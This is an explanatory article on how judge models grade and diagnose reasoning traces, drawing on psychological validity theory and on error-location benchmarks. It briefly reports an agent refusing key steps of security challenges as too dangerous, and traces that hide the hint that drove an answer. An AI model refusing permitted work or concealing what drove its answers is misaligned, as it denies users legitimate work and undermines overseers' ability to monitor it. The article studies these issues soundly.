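# Diagnosing model errors and scoring reasoning quality from reasoning traces: the assumptions behind judge-based analysis

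## What does it mean to have a judge read a model's reasoning?

A language model usually writes out some working before it answers a problem. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers and developers read traces to find out what went wrong in a failed attempt, to grade the reasoning behind a successful one, and to produce training data for other models. Traces are too many and too long for people to read them all, so developers and researchers usually instruct a second language model to assess them. This second model is called the judge, and a person who does the same job is called a human judge.

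### The trace and its steps

A trace for a mathematics problem may be a few paragraphs long. For an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many turns, the trace also includes its actions and what it observed after each one. Developers store all this in logs. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), logs include prompts, the model's responses and reasoning, tool calls and their outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

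An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A shop receives 14 boxes of mugs, 12 to a box, and 8 mugs arrive broken. It sells the first 100 good mugs at $5 each and the remaining ones at $4 each. How much money does it take? The right answer is $740. A model writes:

1. To find the takings, first work out how many mugs the shop can sell.
2. There are 14 boxes of 12, so 14 × 12 mugs arrived.
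3. 14 × 12 = 158.
4. Check: 14 × 10 = 140 and 14 × 2 = 28, which makes 168, not 158. Without the 8 broken mugs, that leaves 160.
5. The mugs sell at $4 each.
6. 160 × 4 = 640, so the shop takes $640.

Step 3 contains an arithmetic slip, which step 4 repairs. Step 5 misreads the problem, and the misreading goes straight into the answer.

The numbered lines make the steps obvious here, but most traces have no such numbering, so someone has to divide them into steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, report that people commonly use simple rules, such as splitting at each sentence or blank line, but that the size of the resulting steps varies with the format of the model's training data. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had this problem when they assembled 3,400 mathematics solutions for experts to mark. Some solutions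 had so many line breaks that single steps were logically incomplete, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model also altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, so they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

How a solution is divided into steps can affect the judge's verdict. If steps 3 and 4 of the mug solution were a single step, a judge could fairly say that the step contains no error, since it ends with the right number.

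### What the judge receives and returns

A judge normally receives the problem, the trace and a set of instructions, and often the correct answer or a full reference solution as well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) provides a typical prompt. The paper tests whether the confidence that small models state after each step drops when they make a mistake, and uses Claude Opus 5.5 to find the mistakes.

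The prompt describes the task as grading a student's step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem. It includes the problem, a reference solution, the correct answer and the student's numbered steps, but not the confidence ratings. The judge must name the earliest step that contains an error. An error can be an arithmetic mistake, a wrong operation or formula, a misread quantity, an unjustified or false assumption, or a step that does not follow. Correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error, nor is a valid method that differs from the reference. The judge should ignore style. It returns the step's number, or −1 if it finds no error, with a one-sentence explanation.

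Given the mug solution, a judge that follows these instructions should return 3. Step 5 is also an error, but the format has room for only one step number. Step 6 is not an error under the rules, because it multiplies correctly using what step 5 supplied. The judge reports only the first error because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, it is debatable what "correct" means for the steps after it, which may follow perfectly well from a false premise.

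In other formats, a judge may give one verdict on the whole trace, or see one step at a time and rule on that step alone. In *ProJudge* (2025), by Ai, Zhou and colleagues, the judge goes through every step and returns whether it is correct, an error type from a list of seven, and a short explanation. This format would catch both faults in the mug solution, labelling step 3 a numerical calculation error and step 5 a question understanding error, but it would not identify which of them caused the wrong answer. Developers of agents often want to know which step caused a failure, and finding that step, known as failure attribution, has grown into a line of research with its own methods.

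### What people use the readings for

A judge can read models' reasoning to build an error taxonomy, a table of the ways models fail. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and J., 2026) gave ten models 660 linear algebra problems and sorted the 1,156 wrong responses under ten main tags, including sign errors, arithmetic errors and "hallucination", its tag for abandoning or fabricating the computation. One judge finds where the work first departs from the correct computation, a second challenges that finding, and a third settles disagreements. Hallucination rose from 17.0% of failures on 3×3 matrices to 47.1% on 5×5 matrices.

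Developers also use step labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to guide a search through possible next steps, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two kinds of training label. Validity labels record whether a step is correct. Utility labels record how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step onward, which researchers can estimate without a judge by having the model continue from the step many times. The two labels can differ for the same step. In the mug solution, step 3 is wrong, but its utility could be nearly as high as that of step 2 if the model usually corrects such errors. Step 5 should rate poorly on both.

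A judge can use a rubric to grade a whole trace. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), by Pathak, Chen and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the model's full response, the correct answer and a rubric. It gives 1 to 5 points on each of four dimensions: faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Each score *s* is converted to (*s* − 1)/4, and the reasoning score is the mean of the four results. A trace with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.75. When nine models were ranked by this score on the traces in which each was most confident, the most accurate model came seventh.

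Rubrics can be much more specific. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) extracts the issues that the court had to settle from Korean court judgments. Its judge checks whether a trace raises each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on it. Of ten possible points, two are for raising the issues and three for resolving them correctly. The other five depend only on whether the model predicted the court's final order, so half of the grade is for the outcome rather than the reasoning.

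When the model is an agent, this reading is called log analysis. A typical question is whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or something else, such as a missing tool. Dubois and colleagues describe an agent that scored unexpectedly low on 40 computer-security challenges. They read some of the logs and found that the agent sometimes refused key steps as too dangerous. They searched for phrases such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models refused in many other words, so keyword matching could not measure how often refusals happened. People use a language model as a judge for tasks like this.

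### Grading an argument or explaining a model

In all of these uses, a judge reads a trace, but the purpose differs. Sometimes the judge grades the trace as a piece of work, like a student's proof. At other times, the judge reads it as evidence of how the model arrived at its answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat logs as evidence in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, where they write that benchmarks show what an agent achieved and "only logs reveal how and why". Logs are fairly reliable evidence of an agent's actions. If the log contains a command that deleted a database, the agent issued that command. The reasons the model wrote down beforehand are less reliable evidence of why it did so, since it could have issued the same command for reasons it did not write down.

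Each use has its own standard. The standard for marking is derivation validity, which means that each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and that together the steps yield the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend checking this mechanically where possible, by verifying the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls. They accept rubric-based judging as a fallback but treat it as weaker evidence.

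When a trace is used to explain the model, the standard is faithfulness, meaning how well the trace reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They were writing about explanations of language-processing models in general, and they warned that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge in court sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model made the prediction. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because checking it would require knowing how the model really works, and someone who knew that would not need the explanation. People's ratings therefore measure plausibility.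 The argument seems to apply equally to a language model that sees only the text. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and proposed measuring faithfulness by degrees.

A trace can be valid or faithful without being both. If the model really did price every mug at $4, step 5 is a faithful report of bad reasoning. A flawless derivation can also accompany an answer that the model recalled from its training data. Training doesn't necessarily make validity and faithfulness coincide. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published recipes for reasoning models mainly reward correct final answers, which encourages whatever text helps to produce them, whether or not it is a valid derivation.

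The two standards are easy to confuse because "faithfulness" can refer to either. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, and only sometimes an accurate picture of the model's internal process. Pathak and colleagues define it in their rubric as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. A judge can check consistency by reading the trace, but can't find a shortcut that the trace doesn't show. Their faithfulness scores were also strongly correlated with those for coherence and utility (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), which suggests that the judge was largely grading one overall quality of the argument.

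The evidential use is common. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. Of these, 244 (24.4%) presented chain of thought as making their own model or dataset interpretable. Another 3.4% described it as an interpretability technique without building on the idea. The share showed no clear decline over the period. It was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous vehicles (17 of 27). Only four papers were about law, and one of them made the claim.

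These figures also come from a judge. GPT-4o classified each paper from a few retrieved passages, using a prompt that began by asserting that chain of thought is not interpretable. When Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83, so roughly a quarter seems a fair estimate, but not a precise one. It measures how often authors claim interpretability, which is a broader category than having a judge diagnose errors.

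### Three claims from one flagged step

Suppose that a judge reads the mug solution and flags step 3. At least three different conclusions might go into a report.

**The text contains an error.** This claim is true because 14 × 12 is 168, which anyone can check. It is about the written argument and requires no assumptions about how the model works.

**"This error changed the answer."** The text suggests that the slip in step 3 did not, because step 4 replaces 158 with 168 and no later step uses the wrong figure. Had the slip stood, the same solution would have ended at $600, not $640. Correcting step 3 alone still gives $640, whereas correcting step 5 gives 100 × 5 + 60 × 4 = $740. These checks show only how the written steps depend on each other. To learn how the slip affected the model, an experimenter would have to restore the run to step 3, put in the right product, let the model continue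 many times, and see whether it reached $740 more often. It might, because a model that has just corrected itself could conceivably be more likely to misread the next premise.

One trace cannot support the claim that **the model tends to fail this way**, however good the judge. That requires many problems, representative of the ones of interest, and a count of how often the same fault occurs and makes the answer wrong. The count also depends on the labelling rule. A taxonomy that tags the first error in each failed solution would label this one as an arithmetic error. If many failures looked like it, a developer who relied on the counts would train the model on multiplication, and the model would continue to misread prices.

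*LinAlg-Bench* goes a step beyond the third claim. Agarwal and colleagues infer from the change in error types that the models run into a limit of working memory. Their other evidence is chiefly that accuracy collapses on larger matrices although the algorithm stays the same. They also compared the tags with 593 labels assigned by hand and found 92.6% agreement. This agreement supports the tags as descriptions of the text, but it does not test the working-memory explanation, which is a claim about what happens inside the models.

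## What has to be true for the reading to support a conclusion about the model?

Suppose a judge flags step 5 of the mug solution, "The mugs sell at $4 each", and a developer concludes that the model fails because it misreads conditions in word problems. The developer has not observed any misreading. The model carried out a computation and wrote a trace along the way. Software then prepared a copy of the trace for the judge, the judge attached a label to one step, and the developer turned that label into a claim:

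computation → trace → version shown to the judge → label → claim about the model

To get from the label back to the model, the developer has to make an assumption at every arrow, and usually more than one.

### The assumptions at each link

At the first arrow, the developer assumes that the trace includes what caused the answer. If the model produced $640 because it had seen a similar problem with that answer, step 5 may fit the answer without being the reason for it. Readers also tend to assume that a step's wording shows how important it is. Step 4 begins with "Check", which sounds like a turning point, but the model might have used 168 no matter what it wrote there.

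Some uses depend on the trace being a valid derivation, such as giving pupils a model's solution or collecting solutions with correct answers to train another model. Someone looking for errors doesn't need this assumption, because they hope to find invalid steps.

The judge's copy of the reasoning may differ from what the model wrote, so a conclusion about the model assumes that nothing that would have changed the label is missing. When Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide solutions into new steps, it occasionally altered the content. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, cut reasoning to 4,000 characters before passing it to a panel of three judge models. Some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning.

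Three more assumptions concern the label. First, the judge must be able to detect and locate errors. Second, it must assess the reasoning, not the final answer or the style. For example, a judge that flags step 5 in a solution ending at $640 should still flag it if someone changes the last line to $740. Third, the label must measure the property it is named after. "Question understanding error" could cover several faults that might need different remedies: the model misread the sentence about prices, read it correctly but later lost track of it, or dropped the condition to make the sum easier.

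The last arrow depends on the blamed step having caused the failure. Any claim about what the model tends to do also requires that the sampled traces represent its behaviour. A developer who reads only failed solutions can't tell whether the same misreading is just as common in successful ones.

Each assumption could be false, and for each there is an observation that would count against it.

| Assumption | Observation that would refute it | Uses that need it |
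|---|---|---|
| The judge sees what the model wrote | Restoring a missing or altered passage changes the label | Every use |
| The judge can detect and locate errors | The judge misses errors that experimenters planted, flags sound steps or names the wrong step | Every use, though locating matters only where the user needs to know the step |
| The judge assesses the reasoning, not the answer or the style | The verdict on a step changes when an experimenter alters only the final answer or the phrasing | Every use |
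| The labels measure the intended property | Two reasonable measures of the property disagree systematically, or the label follows some other property more closely | Every use |
| The trace is a valid derivation | A correct answer comes after a false step that the answer depends on, or after a gap in the argument | Trusting an answer because of its argument; training on traces selected for correct answers |
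| The trace mentions what drove the answer | A change to the prompt changes the answer, but the trace never mentions what changed | Explaining an answer; ruling out a hidden influence |
| A step's wording shows its importance | Removing or changing a step that sounds decisive leaves the answers as they were, while changing a dull one shifts them | Picking out the steps that mattered by reading |
| The blamed step caused the failure | With that step corrected, the model continues from there and fails as often as before | Failure attribution; deciding what to repair |
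| The sampled traces represent the model's behaviour | The fault is much rarer or more common in a fresh sample of the tasks of interest | Claims about a model's tendencies; comparing models |

Grading an argument requires only the first four assumptions. A causal diagnosis of how a model tends to fail requires every assumption except valid derivation. Most of the assumptions can hold partly, and a result for one judge, model and set of tasks may not carry over to others.

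### Validity, from psychological testing

Psychologists make the same kind of inference when they use a personality score to measure something they can't observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term "construct" for an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show in their test performance. When no available criterion fully defines the attribute, they argued, researchers should state how it relates to other constructs and to things they can observe, and then check whether those relations hold. They called this set of relations a nomological network.

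In their invented example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation gains support if X also correlates with peers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock (0.55). The ambition interpretation loses support if X is unrelated to social class and vocational aims. The working-memory limit that Agarwal and colleagues inferred from their error counts is a construct in this sense. It would need predictions of its own, for example that errors on matrices of the same size fall when the model can store intermediate results elsewhere.

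Cronbach and Meehl also warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. They imagined researchers checking a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist had called one patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Human labels can have the same weakness when researchers use them as the standard for a judge. A new instrument may even prove better than the criterion. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers later replaced touch as the criterion because they gave more regular results and fitted a theory of heat. A judge could come to deserve more trust than the human labels, but the evidence would have to go beyond agreement with those labels.

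In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. He used "score" for any coded summary of performance, including qualitative judgements, so a judge's label counts as one. His remark about student portfolios also applies well to traces. People draw conclusions from a portfolio about both the quality of the work and the student's knowledge and skills, and both conclusions need support.

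Messick named two ways a measure can fail. In construct underrepresentation, it leaves out part of the construct, as a reasoning rubric would if it covered only arithmetic. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary with something outside the construct, as they would if a judge rewarded fluent prose.

He also counted the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, although a harmful consequence counts against the score's meaning only if a fault in the measure caused it. If labels lead a developer to train a model on the wrong skill, the wasted training is evidence against the labels as a diagnosis. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objected that "validity" had come to cover two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for a particular use of it. The profession's testing standards join the two,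 and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defended that as progress. The joint definition seems to fit trace reading better, since the same label needs different assumptions for different uses.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned these ideas into a procedure in which a researcher first writes out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion, including its assumptions, and then tests the assumptions most open to doubt. His example is an algebra test that places students in either calculus or a remedial course. Its users assume that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, that the pass mark is in the right place and, less obviously, that the remedial course works. Evidence about the pass mark would be much more useful than a study showing that calculus uses algebra, which nobody doubts.

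Kane wrote that such an argument is "no stronger than its weakest links", and it may well be weaker. If each of the eight assumptions behind a causal diagnosis held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all eight would hold in only 43% of cases.

However, one failed assumption doesn't always invalidate the whole argument. If the placement test predicted success in calculus poorly because the calculus teacher also covers the algebra, it could still be a good measure of algebra. But if its scores depended heavily on reading skill, the conclusions about both algebra and calculus would be in doubt. Similarly, the labels may still describe the text correctly if correcting the blamed steps doesn't prevent failures, but nothing in the table is reliable if the judge can't find errors.

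Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, described the argument as a chain of eight links, from giving students the tasks to the later effects on the students, and listed threats to each link. They noted that it is tempting to work on the links that are easy to study with numbers, but that this gains nothing unless the weakest link also improves. The temptation is strong for people who use judges, because agreement between two sets of labels takes minutes to compute, whereas finding out what caused a model's answer takes an experiment.

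### Validity in AI evaluation

Researchers have applied this theory mostly to benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers traced each benchmark from the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, through the task and the metric, to the claim. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were for phenomena that have no agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers' coding was only moderately reliable, with agreement beyond chance averaging 0.52 (1 is perfect) on 46 papers that two people coded.

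Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors analyse errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems like the one about the mugs, where a wrong answer can come from poor reading, logic or arithmetic. The advice is sensible, but benchmark authors who use a judge for the error analysis also need evidence that the judge's labels are accurate.

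Another test is whether measures of the same concept agree with each other more than with measures of different concepts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) applied this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Sometimes a shared design, such as the same scoring format, made rankings more alike than a shared concept did.

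Scores for reasoning need the same scrutiny. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, measure "local logical coherence" with a classifier that looks for contradictions between consecutive sentences. On the mug solution, such a classifier might flag steps 3 and 4, where the model corrects itself. It isn't designed to catch the error in step 5, which contradicts the problem rather than the sentence before it. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the coherence score had no statistically significant correlation with any of five other measures, including accuracy and consistency. Şenol and colleagues take this as evidence that the score measures something the others don't. But a very noisy score would also fail to correlate with them, so supporting that claim requires a second measure of coherence that agrees with the first.

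Even a narrow term can refer to more than one construct. Young used three classifiers to measure how many of the same 10,276 traces acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer, and got 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The rates differed mainly because some classifiers counted a mention of the hint, while the strictest required the hint to serve as a reason for the answer.

### What people can report about their own thinking

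Kane advises starting with the most doubtful assumption. For explanations of a model's behaviour, that is probably the assumption that the trace mentions what drove the answer. Psychologists have long disagreed about the same assumption for people's explanations of their own behaviour.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead explain them using general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a judgement. As evidence, they noted that observers given only a description of the situation tended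 to offer the same explanations as the participants. These explanations can still be correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

The finding about observers raises a concern for judge-based analysis. A judge model was trained on much the same kinds of text as the model it evaluates, and may favor the same kinds of explanation. It could then accept a wrong explanation because it would have generated the same one.

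Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that spoken reports can be good evidence if researchers collect them properly. People can report what they are attending to if they speak during the task or immediately afterwards. Thinking aloud may slow them down but should not change the course of their thinking. Asking them to explain or justify themselves can change it, because they then have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Questions that come late, or that ask why in general terms, encourage guessing. Even a good report is incomplete, because people don't attend to automatic processes and so can't report them. On this view, the stocking study doesn't discredit thinking aloud, because the shoppers had probably never attended to position and were questioned only after they had chosen. Messick accepted think-aloud records as evidence of how people solve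 test items, and listed them alongside eye movements and response times, which don't depend on what anyone says.

A trace that a model writes before its answer resembles thinking aloud in its timing, while an explanation requested afterwards is closer to what the shoppers gave. The trace is in one way better evidence of reasoning than speech is, because a model takes in its own earlier text as it writes and can use it as working memory. If a calculation is too long for the model to complete without writing down intermediate results, the calculation has to depend partly on the text.

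The analogy does not extend to why the conditions work. Ericsson and Simon relied on a theory of human attention in which the information that guides a person's next step is also the information the person can put into words. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for language models. Researchers can check that thinking aloud leaves people's performance unchanged, but writing out reasoning often improves a model's performance, as Barez and colleagues note. This suggests that writing the text affects the computation, but not that the words play the role in it that a reader would expect. Models also learn to reason in writing from human explanations, so they could produce text that resembles thinking aloud whether or not they work through the problem that way.

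### How much does a trace have to reveal?

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it meets three conditions. Procedural soundness requires the steps to follow correct standards of reasoning, such as those of logic or law. Causal relevance requires the answer to depend on the steps. If negating a statement in the trace doesn't change the answer, the statement was irrelevant. Completeness requires the trace to include all the relevant causes of the answer. In their example, a model must find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the trace omits the reason for the answer.

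The soundness condition works well for deciding whether to trust a model's conclusion, but poorly for diagnosing errors. An accurate report of bad reasoning, which step 5 may be, would fail the condition, so the traces developers most want to read would be unfaithful by definition. The negation test can also miss results that the model relied on. If a model works out 14 × 12 twice, negating either result may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model needed one of them.

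Barez and colleagues are less strict about completeness. They allow that a trace can give enough insight for a particular task without matching the internal computation one to one. This is close to the opposing view, that a trace can be useful evidence without meeting all three conditions. Young cites a related distinction from Meek and colleagues between faithfulness and monitorability, which is roughly how well an outside reader can use the trace to keep watch on the model. The two can differ. For example, if an agent writes down a plan to delete a file and then deletes it, the trace is good evidence that the deletion was not an accident, even if it omits half of what led to the plan.

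A trace that mentions a hint can be strong evidence that the hint changed the model's answer, even if traces often omit such hints, but an omission is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names a hint as its reason in 40% of the cases where the hint changed its answer and in 2% of the cases where it did not. If the probability that the hint changed the answer starts at 50%, a trace that names the hint raises it to 95%, while a trace that doesn't lowers it only to 38%. Estimating the real rates requires experiments that compare the model's answers with and without the hint, and the rates may differ between models and kinds of hint.

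## Can judges find errors that are known to be in the text?

Researchers can test whether a judge detects and locates errors even if they know nothing about how a model reasons. They give the judge solutions with errors at known locations and count how often it finds them. They also need to include solutions without errors, because otherwise a judge that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

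### Where the known errors come from

Some researchers ask experts to mark the errors in solutions that models wrote. This tests a judge on the kinds of error it will meet in practice, but the work is slow and experts often disagree. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of human labour for 200 solutions to competition problems. Zheng and colleagues gave each ProcessBench solution, along with a reference solution, to three people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. When the three disagreed, more people marked it, up to five in all, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, the first three people agreed only 47.8% of the time. Scores on ProcessBench therefore come from the clearer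 cases, and some of the remaining labels may still be wrong.

Other researchers insert errors into correct solutions, so they know where each error is and can show the judge the original as a control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this method because natural errors are hard to control. Its researchers checked by hand that each of their 42 altered traces contained exactly one intended error. Such checks are worthwhile because an edit can be harmless or can introduce a second error. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with planted flaws, reviewers treat an item as suspicious if the strongest judges keep missing the flaw while several weaker ones get it right.

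The main doubt about seeded errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Ai and colleagues, who used seeded errors to train judges, acknowledge this possibility.

### Why benchmarks ask for the earliest error

Researchers disagree about how to mark the steps that follow an error. Step 6 of the mug solution is correct under the rules in Theron's prompt, but Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark every step derived from a mistake as wrong. The first error is the same step under both rules, which is why many benchmarks only test whether a judge can find that step.

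But the first error may be trivial. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected expert labels for 888 model-written proofs and found that minor slips often came before the flaw that made a proof invalid. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. In the mug solution, step 3 would be recoverable and step 5 fatal. A judge that names step 3 gets full marks on a first-error benchmark, even if it missed the misreading that led to the wrong answer.

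An error may also become visible only after the step that introduces it. For example, a wrong diagnosis may look reasonable at first and conflict with something several steps later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that works forwards and stops at the first step it can't accept will blame the later step. The paper's method also checks whether each step supports the next, and tries repairing the steps most likely to be wrong. It was tested on sums over triangles of numbers, where larger triangles require longer reasoning. A forward-only method scored 99.4% on the smallest triangles and 46.6% on the largest. The paper's method scored 98.4% and 56.5%, so it did better on the largest triangles, but its score still fell sharply as the reasoning got longer.

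Some of a judge's success in locating the first error can come from guessing where errors usually occur. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI science agents, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first tool call. A judge that always named that step would be right equally often without reading anything, whereas a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. Errors in ProcessBench also tend to come early. A judge's accuracy at locating errors is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with that of the best fixed guess.

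### How well judges find natural errors

In ProcessBench, published in December 2024, Zheng and colleagues score a judge on two accuracies: how often it identifies the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. They combine these using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that accepts every solution gets 0% on the flawed ones and 100% on the correct ones, so it scores 0. In the paper, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

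Researchers were still using ProcessBench in November 2026, for example in *GPRM* (2026), a paper on process reward models. A process reward model from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) averaged 64.3 on it. Wang and colleagues report that, on the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 located 80.7% of first errors and accepted 79.3% of correct solutions when it read each solution in a single pass.

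These scores probably overstate how well the same judges would do on current models' work. ProcessBench uses solutions from 2024 open models, and Pandit and colleagues found that a weaker model's errors are easier to catch. Their benchmark uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which require a proof. On the same task of finding the first error, GPT-5 scored 69.7, o4-mini 57.6 and GPT-4.1 21.3. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on this benchmark.

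The weaker judges failed mainly by accepting almost every solution. Pandit and colleagues report the arithmetic and harmonic means of each judge's accuracy on correct and flawed solutions, and the two accuracies can be calculated from these means. GPT-4.1 accepted about 93% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only about 12% of the flawed ones. o4-mini also accepted about 93% of the correct solutions, and it located the first error in about 42% of the flawed ones.

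A judge's score also depends on how the prompt words the task. When judges had to label every step, and the first step they labelled as wrong counted as their answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while the score of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested newer judges on undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. Each judge had to label each proof valid or invalid and explain its verdict. Another model then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

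| Judge | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects them for reasons that match the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation did not match the experts'. In an error taxonomy, those explanations would produce wrong labels even though the verdicts were right. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge, keeping only those on which a smaller judge gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly. The rates would presumably be better on a typical set of proofs.

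Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs but rarely rejected a valid one, which could mean that it understood the proofs less well than GPT-5.5 or that it was more lenient. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, showed that leniency can vary within a single model. They recorded a judge's internal activations just before it correctly rejected a step and just before it wrongly accepted one, and took the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the judge's activations while it worked made it stricter, so it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. A difference in strictness can therefore look like a difference in skill when judges are compared on only correct or only incorrect solutions.

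Judges are consistently worse at locating an error than at noticing that something is wrong. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 when it only had to judge whether a proof was correct and 0.75 when it also had to show where and how a faulty proof failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 0.98 to 0.93. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges on runs by tool-using agents, the best judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of runs. Judges can do much worse on long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two large open models located the failure in under 20% of software-engineering runs.

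### Seeded errors and false alarms

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured detection, location and false alarms on the same solutions. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset of model-written mathematics solutions in which people labelled every step. The selected solutions had a median length of 13 steps, all labelled correct and useful. In each solution, they replaced one randomly chosen step between 30% and 90% of the way through and left the others unchanged. A language model wrote the replacement, with instructions to make it plausible on its own but inconsistent with the earlier steps, for example by reversing a comparison or misapplying a rule.

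The judge had two tasks. In the first, it saw the steps up to and including the altered one and had to say whether that last step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to name the first step that did not follow, or return −1 if there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
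| **Single step:** flags the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flags the original step (false alarm) | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solution:** reports an error in the altered version | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Names the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reports an error in the intact version (false alarm) | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest detection rate, but it also flags almost three times as many sound steps as o4-mini does. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 65.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 81.6 for o4-mini.

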